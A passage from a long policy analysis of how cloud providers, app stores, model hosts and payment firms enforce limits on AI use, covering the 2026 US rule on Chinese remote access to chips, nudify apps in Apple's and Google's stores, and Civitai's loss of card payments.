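- *Linked data centres.* The government adds up the computing at sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. Two connected sites with 500 chips each count as one site with 1,000.
- *Changes of use.* If the Japanese company buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the company in Beijing, the rule covers the change, even if someone else now holds the chips.
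- *Foreign products.* US export rules normally exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American content. A server builder can't use that exemption here, so an American chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is more serious for a cloud company than most fines, since a company that can't buy new chips will soon have little to offer. In the earlier formula, *F* is close to the value of the whole AI business, so it can outweigh even a very large customer's payments. Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, which adds pressure on companies that thought they had complied.

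Another part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the US may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

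Stan also describes the exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. These systems can need a lot of computing, and the exception lets Chinese companies keep renting it for this purpose. But providers can't tell from a bill whether a customer is training a recommender or a chatbot, and both can run on the same chips. They have to rely on the customer's word, a contract or some way of classifying the workload, and customers have an incentive to call their work recommendation so that it qualifies.

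### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals about 750 H100s. With the formula for total computing, their combined speed at 35% utilisation is

750 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP a second.

At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.8 × 10^8 seconds, or 12 years. Newer chips don't shorten the run, because a chip that is twice as fast has twice the TPP, so only half as many fit under the threshold. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation, the run would take more than four years.

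| H100s | Total TPP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 12 million | 12 years |
| 7,500 | 120 million | 1.2 years |
| 37,000 | 592 million | 89 days |
| 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 33 days |

A government that wanted only to find training runs of this size could set the threshold about 50 times higher, check far fewer customers, and still catch any developer who tried to finish one in three months. The low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to limit the total computing available to a rival country's companies, whatever they use it for. Chinese companies need many chips to serve users, run experiments and train medium-sized models, as well as for their biggest training runs.

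The trigger for § 744.24 is where a company has its headquarters, not what a model can do or whether anyone has tested it. A French company could rent 100,000 chips in the Japanese data centre without triggering the rule, while a Chinese company would trigger it with 800. In its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The announcement mentions national security but not the safety of AI models.

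The rule slows down a Chinese developer who rents abroad but doesn't shut the developer out. A cluster just under the threshold can perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is a twelfth of the total in Executive Order 14110 but still enough for useful work.

Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to an early count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The summary also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. These figures suggest intermediaries responded within days, well before the February deadline. But they come from a single firm and don't separate the deals the government meant to stop from lawful ones that would have received a licence. Some of the delayed business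 may resume once companies understand the rule.

### Ways round the limits

#### Splitting work across providers

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. It now has 7,000 chips, but no provider has crossed the threshold. If the ten clusters worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over 15 months.

Training one model across distant data centres would be slower than training it in one, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are much slower than the cables inside one. Splitting suits work that divides easily, such as running a finished model for many users or training several small ones. The limit on linked data centres applies to an operator's own connected sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the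 computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that keeps its sites apart may therefore be able to stay under the threshold at each one.

Splitting the work evenly among ten providers would also weaken a scheme based on total operations, because each provider would see only a tenth of the total. Egan and Heim thought that providers would need to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent this. But competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim also wanted the government to publish guidance on what providers could share.

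#### False identities

A headquarters test works only if the provider can discover who is behind an account. A developer could register a company in a third country, hide its owners, and rent computing power through it. It could also buy from a reseller, which would then be the cloud provider's customer. The 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers for that reason. Chip sales have the same weakness. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

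Such deception is riskier for large orders. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 750 chips cost about $13 million a year. A provider can reasonably ask a new company with that budget where its money comes from and who uses the service. Asking every hobbyist the same questions would be impractical, and a patient customer could avoid them by dividing a large order among many small companies. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, even though they can see where the money goes next.

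#### Disguised workloads

A customer who wants to hide a training run could slow the traffic between chips, add pauses, or mix the run with other jobs so that it looks like a service answering users. These methods can partly hide the run, but they waste computing that the customer has paid for, making the run longer and more expensive.

Hiding the total is much harder, because the provider counts the chip-hours itself. The provider can also see how many H100s a Chinese company rents without analyzing the company's work, which is one practical advantage of basing the November rule on capacity. But capacity doesn't distinguish between uses, so any exception for a harmless use, like the one for recommenders, again requires the provider to check what the customer is doing, which the customer can disguise.

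#### Privately owned clusters

Cloud rules don't affect a developer that owns its chips unless the law treats it as its own cloud provider, as Heim and colleagues recommend. The rules can't be enforced at all against a foreign government's companies once the chips are on its territory, because remote off-switches remain largely theoretical.

This gap may be very large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips, or more than a thousand times the threshold of § 744.24. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind the estimate, and smuggling is hard to measure, so the true figure could differ considerably. But even a tenth as many chips would be enough for several very large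 training runs a year.

Tighter cloud rules could also push more work onto such clusters. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them overseas. American providers would then see less of the training. Egan and Heim similarly warned in 2023 that cutting off rentals would lead China to concentrate on its own capacity.

#### Harm after training

Limits on training do little about models that are already trained. The developer can move the finished model to another provider, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can run them. Running one copy takes far less computing than training. A server with eight H100s can run many large open-weight models, and its TPP of about 128,000 is roughly 1% of the November threshold. A group could rent that server anywhere in the world to use a model for fraud or hacking without coming near the limit.

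This matters less for denying AI to a rival government, which would need very many copies of a model to automate much of its economy or armed forces. But to prevent fraud or hacking, the provider would have to recognise misuse among many customers whose hardware data look the same, which would mean reading customers' material or waiting for a complaint.

### Has anyone enforced a cloud duty written for safety?

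The 2024 proposal is the closest the US government has come to imposing such a duty. Under its reporting requirement, which was aimed at malicious hacking, officials would have learned when a foreign customer trained a powerful model. The provider would not have had to check whether the developer had tested the model or refuse to run a dangerous one. The proposal never took effect, so the government had nothing to enforce.

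The binding rules are about denying access. They carry a clear legal threat and, according to SemiAnalysis, have already changed what companies do. None of them would require a cloud provider to detect, report or stop an American developer's training of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Extending the controls on China's access to computing to cover AI safety would take more than a change of threshold. To enforce the China controls, a provider needs to know where a customer's parent company is and how many chips the customer rents, and it can find out both. Stopping a dangerous model requires knowing what the model can do, which a provider can't learn from its billing records. Perhaps the provider could refuse to run any model without a certificate from an outside tester, as Heim and colleagues suggest with their example of licences. The provider then wouldn't have to assess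 models itself, but some other body would first have to test them and issue the certificates.

Cloud companies have older safety duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. These duties concern particular illegal files that a provider can recognise, and they don't depend on how much computing the customer used.

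## What can app stores enforce?

An app store can install and test a finished app before the public can download it, while a cloud provider can count the chips a customer uses but can't tell what the customer's model will do. Apple controls almost every way to get an app onto an iPhone, and Google runs the main store for Android phones, so a government that persuades these two companies to enforce its rules can cover most of the market for phone apps.

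### From review to removal

A developer submits an app with a description, screenshots and an age rating, and the store checks the app against its rules before publishing it. The store also checks updates. But when an AI app's model runs on a remote server, the developer can change the model, or the web page the app displays, without submitting an update. Even if the developer changes nothing, reviewers have to work out what users could get the model to produce. As Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* points out, this is much harder than checking screenshots and descriptions.

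If an approved app breaks the rules, the store can demand changes, limit which searches show it, or remove it. Both companies run separate storefronts for different countries, so they can obey a national regulator by removing an app in that country while still offering it elsewhere, as Apple does when the Chinese authorities object to an app. But the storefront depends on the country of the user's account, so people can get round the removal by opening an account in another country.

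The harshest sanction is to close the developer's account, which takes down all of the developer's apps. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes posts by Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, criticising how Apple now does this. He writes that in his time a separate fraud team closed accounts, and only for offences such as payment fraud and fake ratings, but that since about the middle of 2026 reviewers have closed accounts themselves with no apparent oversight. In one case the developer of an AI photo app received a notice that named no app, version or date. Shoemaker is describing Apple from the outside, but the risk he points to is plausible, since the reviewers who are tired of a developer's resubmissions also decide whether the developer was dishonest.

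A ban hurts an established company with 20 popular apps far more than someone who can register a new company next week. Bans therefore deter honest developers and careless ones more than they deter professional abusers.

Removing an app stops new downloads from the store, but installed copies normally stay on people's phones and work for as long as the developer keeps the server running. The developer can also send customers to a website that opens in the phone's browser. The 16 "undressing" websites targeted in San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit drew 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to TechSpot. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store, and Apple has to allow alternative stores in the European Union.

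Removing an app from a store mainly affects people who would not go to much trouble to get it, such as a teenager who searches the store on a whim. That could still prevent a good deal of harm, because making a fake nude of a classmate is often just as impulsive.

### Apps in plain view

In April 2024 Apple removed three apps that advertised the ability to make nonconsensual nudes, but only after 404 Media, a technology news site, sent it links to the apps and their advertisements.

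The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an investigative group, carried out a much larger search. On 27 January 2026 it reported finding 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)). Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps (Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*). People had downloaded them more than 700 million times and spent over $117 million on them, and Apple's store listed some as suitable for children as young as four (Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*).

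All the apps on Apple's store had passed its review. Apple asked for a list of them and later told CNBC that it had removed 28, AppleInsider reported. Google also removed more than two dozen.

The Tech Transparency Project's second report, *Dangerous by Design*, came out on 15 April and tested whether the stores' own search tools led people to such apps. The researchers set up new accounts, searched each store for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and downloaded the first ten results for each. They then uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked the apps to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. Eighteen of the 46 apps from Apple's store could do this, as could 20 of the 49 from Google's.

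The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Google's store suggested "nudie video apps" when a researcher began typing "nudify". The apps TTP identified had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 of them were rated suitable for minors. Apple removed 15 apps after TTP and Bloomberg News reported them, and Google removed seven.

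Some apps appear in both the January and April figures, so adding the figures together would count those apps twice. Both sets include every download of apps that also have harmless uses, such as turning a photo into a cartoon, so they show how many people had access to the tool, not how many made a fake nude. TTP's count of April apps also includes some that would show a woman "scantily clad" but not nude.

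TTP and the app companies disagreed about which images were prohibited. TTP argued that putting a real woman in a bikini broke Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. A lawyer for one app, Reface, replied that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it fully complied. Another company, Kindroid, said that swimwear isn't sexual content under any standard definition.

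A Cornell and Georgetown team found the same problem with a different method. It tested 155 face-swapping apps with four sets of images and found 109 of them unsafe, all of which accepted all four sets, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report. Another 16 apps refused some attempts but not all, according to Indicator, which leaves at most 30 that refused every time. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores were applying the necessary precautions.

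### From complaints to a legal threat

Victims and officials could now take intermediaries to court under California's deepfake law, whereas journalists and campaigners could only embarrass the stores. The governor had approved Assembly Bill 621, which strengthened the law, on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025)). According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the key words are "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets".

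Another legislative analysis justifies this in terms of Kraakman's first condition. Direct penalties rarely reach the main perpetrators, so the bill also covers hosting providers, payment processors and promoters that help them. A victim can recover up to $50,000, or $250,000 if the violation was malicious, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking service. According to the same summary, a court could presume a provider at fault if the provider received evidence that its service was enabling deepfake pornography and failed to act.

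That presumption gives a store a strong reason to deal with any app that someone reports, but a much weaker reason to look for others. The words "knowingly" and "recklessly" leave a store some room to argue that it didn't know about a particular app, although that argument gets harder to make after several public reports of dozens of similar apps.

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the request, reported that 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general in May 2026 to take legal action against Apple and Google. In letters dated 16 July, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu accused the two companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography. The letters named eight apps on Apple's store and five on Google's, one of which had more than a million downloads, and gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply.

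The companies reacted within about two days. Google said it had removed all five apps. Apple said it had removed three, was closing those developers' accounts, and had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal (9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*). Apple's statement covers only seven of the eight apps.

The financial threat depends largely on what counts as a violation. At the minimum penalty of $25,000, one violation per app would cost the two companies $325,000 in total, a negligible sum for either. If each sale to a user were a violation, a thousand sales would cost $25 million. No court appears to have settled this for an app store. In a September letter to Meta, Chiu said his office had recently investigated nudify apps, but he did not mention a lawsuit against Apple or Google.

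Three months after the letters, TTP tested the stores again. It set up four accounts for fictional 13-year-olds, two with each company, and searched for image-editing and face-swapping apps. TTP downloaded 135 apps that could undress people in images or put their faces on nude bodies (Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report). Even with parental controls on, it could download 24 of the apps through one Apple account and 51 through one Google account, because they were rated suitable for 13-year-olds. TTP found that both stores largely rely on developers to choose the rating.

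TTP's figures show that a child could still find many nudify apps after two reports, the naming of 13 apps and a threat of prosecution. They don't show whether the number of apps had risen or fallen, because TTP used different methods in January and October.

### Apps built to pass review

Many of the apps in TTP's reports did not hide their undressing feature, and a reviewer would have found it by typing "remove their top". In November 2026 the magazine WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics described a network of apps that hid the feature from reviewers.

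One of the apps, Viefur, offered to turn photos of pets into human-like portraits. Others posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Once installed, each app sent a server details such as the user's language and how the user had reached the app. The server then determined whether the user saw the advertised service or a web page for making explicit images and videos. The researchers could not identify every condition that led to the explicit page, but arriving through an explicit advertisement on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one. A reviewer who opened Viefur in the ordinary way would therefore see the pet portraits.

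Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes a network of over 400 apps and websites available across Apple's and Google's stores. AI Forensics traced 444 app records through website settings and advertisements (林), but on 11 September 2026 only 27 of them were live on Google's store and 21 on Apple's. The 27 had more than 350,000 downloads in total, according to Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*. A user reviewing one of them warned that it contained templates for child sexual abuse material.

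Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, attributed the network to a single operator with hundreds of "disposable" apps and domains. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week. The operator attracted customers with advertisements on Meta's platforms, and 林 reports that the researchers found more than 84,000 matching advertisements since January. Customers could pay through Apple's or Google's own payment services.

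Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it details. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its investigation.

Apple had tightened its guidelines two weeks earlier, on 16 October, to specifically ban apps that hide a harmful feature during review and reveal it after approval. In the same announcement, Apple acknowledged that it already banned hidden features and nudify apps. Tsai, a software developer, took this as a sign that the rules were never the problem. He thinks Apple's reviewers can only punish this kind of deception after it has happened.

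### How Apple and Google defend their record

Apple says it has always prohibited nudify apps, rejected many before publication and removed many others, including some that users reported. It holds developers responsible for filtering what their users make. Apple spokesperson Adam Dema said the apps in the November network had complied with the rules when Apple reviewed them. He said the developers then replaced the approved website with a pornographic one and advertised it on another company's platform.

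Google told reporters in July that it had suspended hundreds of apps with nudification features and restricted searches for terms such as "nudify". In April, Google had said that it investigates and acts when people report violations, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings in its store.

Part of this defence is strong, because outsiders can see the apps that got through but not the ones a store rejected. A run of investigations would therefore make even a careful store look negligent. Google also removed most of the network before WIRED asked about it, which suggests that a store can find disguised apps without a reporter's help. But neither company has published figures to support these statements that would let outsiders estimate what share of nudify apps it stops. Apple's statements are particularly vague, since "many" could mean 50 or 5,000.

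The defence is much weaker for apps whose developers didn't try to hide them, because finding those apps takes little skill or money. If one test takes half an hour, testing all 420 face-swapping apps that the Cornell and Georgetown researchers counted takes 210 hours, so two full-time employees could do this every month. Testing general photo editors, many of which can also undress people, would add to the work, but it would still be a small job for companies that already review every app they publish.

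A low risk of penalties is a likelier main explanation for the stores' lack of vigilance than their share of the revenue, which TTP suggests may be the reason. If users paid the $122 million in TTP's April report and the stores kept between 15% and 30%, the two companies together earned between $18 million and $37 million over the apps' lifetimes. Apple alone takes in more than that in an hour. In terms of the formula *qpF* > *m*, the stores earned little from these apps, but before July 2026 they also had little reason to expect a penalty for carrying them, so nobody inside the companies had much reason to spend time looking.

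Disguised apps are harder to catch, because testing them more often doesn't help if the server always recognises a reviewer. But AI Forensics found the network by following advertisements and comparing the settings of the websites behind the apps, and Apple and Google could use the same methods. They also have the developers' account and payment details, and could install a sample of apps through advertisements, as a customer would. These checks would cost more than ordinary review, and the operators would adapt.

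The November network by itself probably reached far fewer people than the open apps. Its 350,000 downloads on Google's store are less than a tenth of 1% of the 483 million in TTP's April report. The comparison somewhat understates misuse of the disguised apps, since people who arrive through an explicit advertisement are much more likely to want a fake nude than people who download a popular video editor. But it suggests that a store could prevent a good deal of misuse with ordinary testing, even before it could detect disguised apps.

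Some developers responded to exposure by changing their apps. In TTP's January test, DreamFace had produced a topless image, but by the spring it would only put the woman in a bikini. Collart, which had made a video of a woman undressing in the street, by then refused a similar request. The maker of Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat tightened the app's filters, renamed it Chat AI - Simple AI and raised its age rating from 16 to 18. For apps like these, a warning may do more good than removal, because the developer wants to stay in the store and lawful users can keep using the app.

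The operators of disposable apps have no such reason to reform. If they can publish dozens of apps in a week, they can replace 19 that Apple removes within days. To stop them, Apple or Google would have to recognise the same operator behind a new company name. Chiu's demand for regular checks addresses this problem, which removing 13 named apps would not.

### Grok and X

The same stores faced a very different kind of target in January 2026, when the three senators asked them to remove X and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The sexualised images were appearing in public on a major social network, so nobody needed an investigator to find them.

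Neither company permanently removed Grok from its store. When TTP ran its searches for the April report, Grok appeared in both stores, often as the first result.

The case for removal was that it would have put strong pressure on X quickly, while the harm was growing by the day. But it would also have cut off new users from a social network that most people use for lawful speech, over a feature that xAI could change on its own servers. Existing users could still have made the images through installed copies of the app or the website. Officials could also act against xAI directly, as they can against any large AI developer. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing such images (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*).

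When TTP tested Grok in the spring, both the iPhone and Android versions refused to undress women in uploaded photos. The change came after the senators' letter, the attorney general's demand and widespread bad publicity. The tests can't show which of these mattered, or whether the threat of removal from the stores contributed.

The tests also showed that removing the Grok app would not have stopped other apps from producing sexualized images with Grok. Uncensored AI, the app that later changed its name, used Grok to generate its images. When TTP uploaded a photo of a clothed woman, the app returned a topless version. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he hadn't known that Grok could produce such extreme content. Developers can build any number of apps on the same model, and removing one doesn't change what the model will produce for the others. Only xAI, or a developer who adds a filter,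 can change what those apps produce.

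## What can model hosts and payment firms enforce?

Many apps can run on the same open-weight model, so a model host can hinder all of them by refusing to carry it, while an app store has to remove them one at a time. Payment firms can cut off the money that keeps a host or an image service running, even though they never handle the model. In 2025 payment firms cut off Civitai, one of the largest sites for sharing image models, and many of its users moved their models elsewhere.

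### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains why moderators can't judge a model by looking at it, as they usually can with a social media post. The file is a long list of numbers, but it can contain other people's material, because generative models memorise some of their training data. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if users can easily extract an illegal image or a copyrighted text from a model, hosting the model amounts to hosting that material. Models can also combine what they have learned into something new, such as an imitation of a real person's voice, and the law on this is much less settled.

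The same image model can draw a cartoon or a fake nude. Its host could judge it by what the developer intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Gorwa and Veale compare these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check because the model's title and description often reveal it, but an uploader can write an innocent description. To judge actual use, the host would need to know what people do with the model on their own computers. If hosts judged by capability alone, they would have to refuse almost every good image model.

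British law already comes close to a capability test for indecent images of children. Its definition of a "pseudo-photograph" includes data that someone could convert into one. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could sometimes meet this definition.

### How three hosts decided

Hugging Face had no detailed content rules in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had trained the language model on posts from a section of the 4chan forum known for far-right hatred, and had let it post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the online demo and one-click installation. Staff then looked for a way to restrict it to researchers, couldn't find one they trusted, and blocked all access.

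In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that apparently produced recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political use. They published a partly redacted complaint about one model and no complaint about the other, so outsiders can't tell whether a software author, a government or another user prompted the removals. GitHub, a software-sharing site owned by Microsoft, received a Chinese request about similar voice models in 2021 and apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

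GitHub's record on dual-use tools is uneven. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed photos of women, but some copies were still on the site in late 2023. It left up a popular face-swapping program, though for a time it required users to log in before downloading it. In 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers, who publish such code to test defences, objected. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. Gorwa and Veale expect a similar dispute over AI models that can help with hacking.

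Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models and had fewer than ten reported employees in 2023. Its rules prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but not the models that could make them. A moderator checked new images from a model of a real person only if the uploader had labelled it as one, which someone making fake pornography is unlikely to do. Civitai also let users offer "bounties" for building a model of a particular person.

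### Gates, licences and filters

One option short of deletion is to put a model behind a gate, so that users must log in, accept terms or give contact details before downloading it. For Meta's Llama 2 language model, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on an approved list. A gate discourages casual visitors, but hosts don't normally verify contact details, and one approved user can share the file with everyone else. Meta limited its earlier LLaMA model to researchers, but people quickly put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

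A developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Hugging Face promotes the OpenRAIL licences, which prohibit uses such as predicting who will commit a crime or making undeclared realistic fakes of people. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the share of its model collections with such a licence rose from about 0.5% to nearly 10%. But the host has to decide whether someone has broken a licence, which Gorwa and Veale consider more expensive and less consistent than applying the host's own rules.

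Filters that block explicit images work best when the host runs the model on its own machines, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. Of the 1,141 complete models in the collection, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off.

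### What a takedown notice requires

In the European Union, a host becomes liable for illegal material if it knows about the specific item and doesn't remove it quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that a notice must be precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual examination. A notice about an illegal photograph can easily meet this standard, but one warning that a model could produce such photographs often can't, because the host would have to test the model and decide how much misuse makes a general tool unlawful.

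Handling a contested takedown notice can take a lot of work. In October 2020 the American recording industry demanded under copyright law that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, and GitHub complied. After public protests and legal advice that the program didn't break any copy protection, GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers fight such claims. A host the size of Civitai could hardly do the same. Developers can contest a removal themselves, but US copyright law requires them to reveal their identity, which puts off people who publish anonymously.

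Outside copyright, US law protects a host that ignores complaints about most material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, created an exception for intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, websites that publish users' content have had to give victims a way to complain and remove reported images within 48 hours. But Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Takes a Forum* that the Act covers only those who share the images and the platforms that host them, not those who supply the tools. The Act therefore lets a woman demand the removal of a fake nude of herself, but not of a model trained on her face.

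### How a card payment reaches the seller

A card payment to a website passes through several companies:

1. The customer enters the card details, and a *processor* working for the site passes them on.
2. The request goes to the *merchant's bank*, which has agreed to accept card payments for the site.
3. A *card network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it.
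4. The customer's bank sends the money back along the same route, and the companies deduct their fees.

The card network usually has no contract with the website. It writes rules for the banks and can fine a bank whose merchants break them. The merchant's bank puts those rules, and the risk of fines, into its contract with the processor or the site. Mastercard's rules cover illegal sales and sales it thinks could damage its brand. The processor can add its own list of businesses it won't serve. A site therefore has to satisfy the strictest company in the chain, and it may never learn which one objected. Finding a new bank can be difficult because Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that other banks have dropped.

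In the earlier formula, *m* is small for a processor. Suppose a processor keeps 1% of a site's sales after paying the banks and the network. It then earns $10,000 a year from a site with $1 million in annual sales, which is less than one serious fine. The processor also can't sort the site's lawful pictures from its unlawful ones, so it has a strong incentive to drop the whole site or demand that the site remove an entire category.

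Payment processors don't always apply their rules evenly. According to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, Stripe refused to serve the adult industry in 2023 while handling payments for Civitai. A merchant that called itself an AI art site could get an account more easily than a lawful sex worker.

### Counting the deepfake models

Before the payment firms acted, Civitai hosted a large collection of models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used Civitai's data feed to list every model tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. About 80% were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing image model to a particular person or style. Some makers used only 20 photographs, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on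 a powerful home computer.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these targeted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Nearly all were on Civitai, with fewer than 200 on Hugging Face. Not all the targets were famous, and one model tagged "Celebrity" depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

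Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they measured how many such models were available, not how many fake nudes people made with them. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and a few dozen had openly pornographic tags. But explicit tags are a poor guide, because uploaders knew that Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and had reason to avoid such tags. As long as the sample pictures weren't sexual, the model didn't strictly break the site's rules.

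The "Celebrity" models on Civitai had together received tips worth only about $1,500, and one user had uploaded 975 of them. Cutting off payments to uploaders would therefore have changed little. But Civitai itself depended on payments, because it sold memberships and Buzz, a currency users spent to generate images on the site.

### Civitai loses card payments

Civitai later told its users that in January 2025 payment processors had ordered it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to keep both adult content and payments. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped paying users for content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

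Civitai lost its card processor despite these concessions. On 20 May it announced that card payments would stop three days later, but the processor left a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships before the cut-off and promised to accept bank transfers and cryptocurrency within a week.

Civitai then banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing pressure from payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The company told users the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", 404 Media reported. These specialists serve businesses that ordinary processors consider too risky.

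The mainstream processors had demanded the removal of all adult content, most of which involved no real person. Civitai refused, and removed the models that did the clearest harm only when a possible replacement processor required it. Payment pressure achieved something that Civitai's own rules had failed to achieve for two years, but almost as a by-product. Later in 2025 Civitai offered a separate version of the site without adult content for people who wanted to pay by card.

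No public record shows that a government ordered any of this. The new laws probably made the firms more nervous, but the demand to remove all adult content went far beyond what those laws required.

### Where the models went

Users organised a campaign to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some of the models still stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. It also reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words associated with abusive images found over 29,000 models. Probably far fewer of these were abusive, because the search terms included common words such as "realistic" and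 "girl".

Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival host. Payment firms pressured that site too, and in July 2025 it announced restrictions on models of celebrities.

Wang and colleagues found an earlier wave of copying. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, an archive that collects models from other hosts added a large batch from Civitai. The batch made up nearly half of all the rule-breaking models that appeared that month on the eight hosts in their study. Wang and colleagues call it a migration and suggest that the policy influenced developers' choice of site. But a few people with a script could have produced the same spike by copying models to the archive.

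They also found that Civitai received almost as many new rule-breaking models in May (446) as in April (451). This is weak evidence about the ban on models of real people, because the ban came only in late May and the count also includes other models, such as pornographic cartoons and copied film characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study depicted real people. By the end of May 2026, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through the archive.

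For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts in early 2026 from a 4chan board where users ask one another for sexual fakes, and followed the links to 1,451 explicit models. Nearly all of the links, 98.7%, led to a single archive. Hosts had deleted 63% of the models there at least once, but people could still download them through other links.

Medeiros and colleagues found that people talked more about models and other tools on a different 4chan board in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed people there. The rise was brief and came two months after the ban, so it may have had another cause.

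### Lawful games disappear

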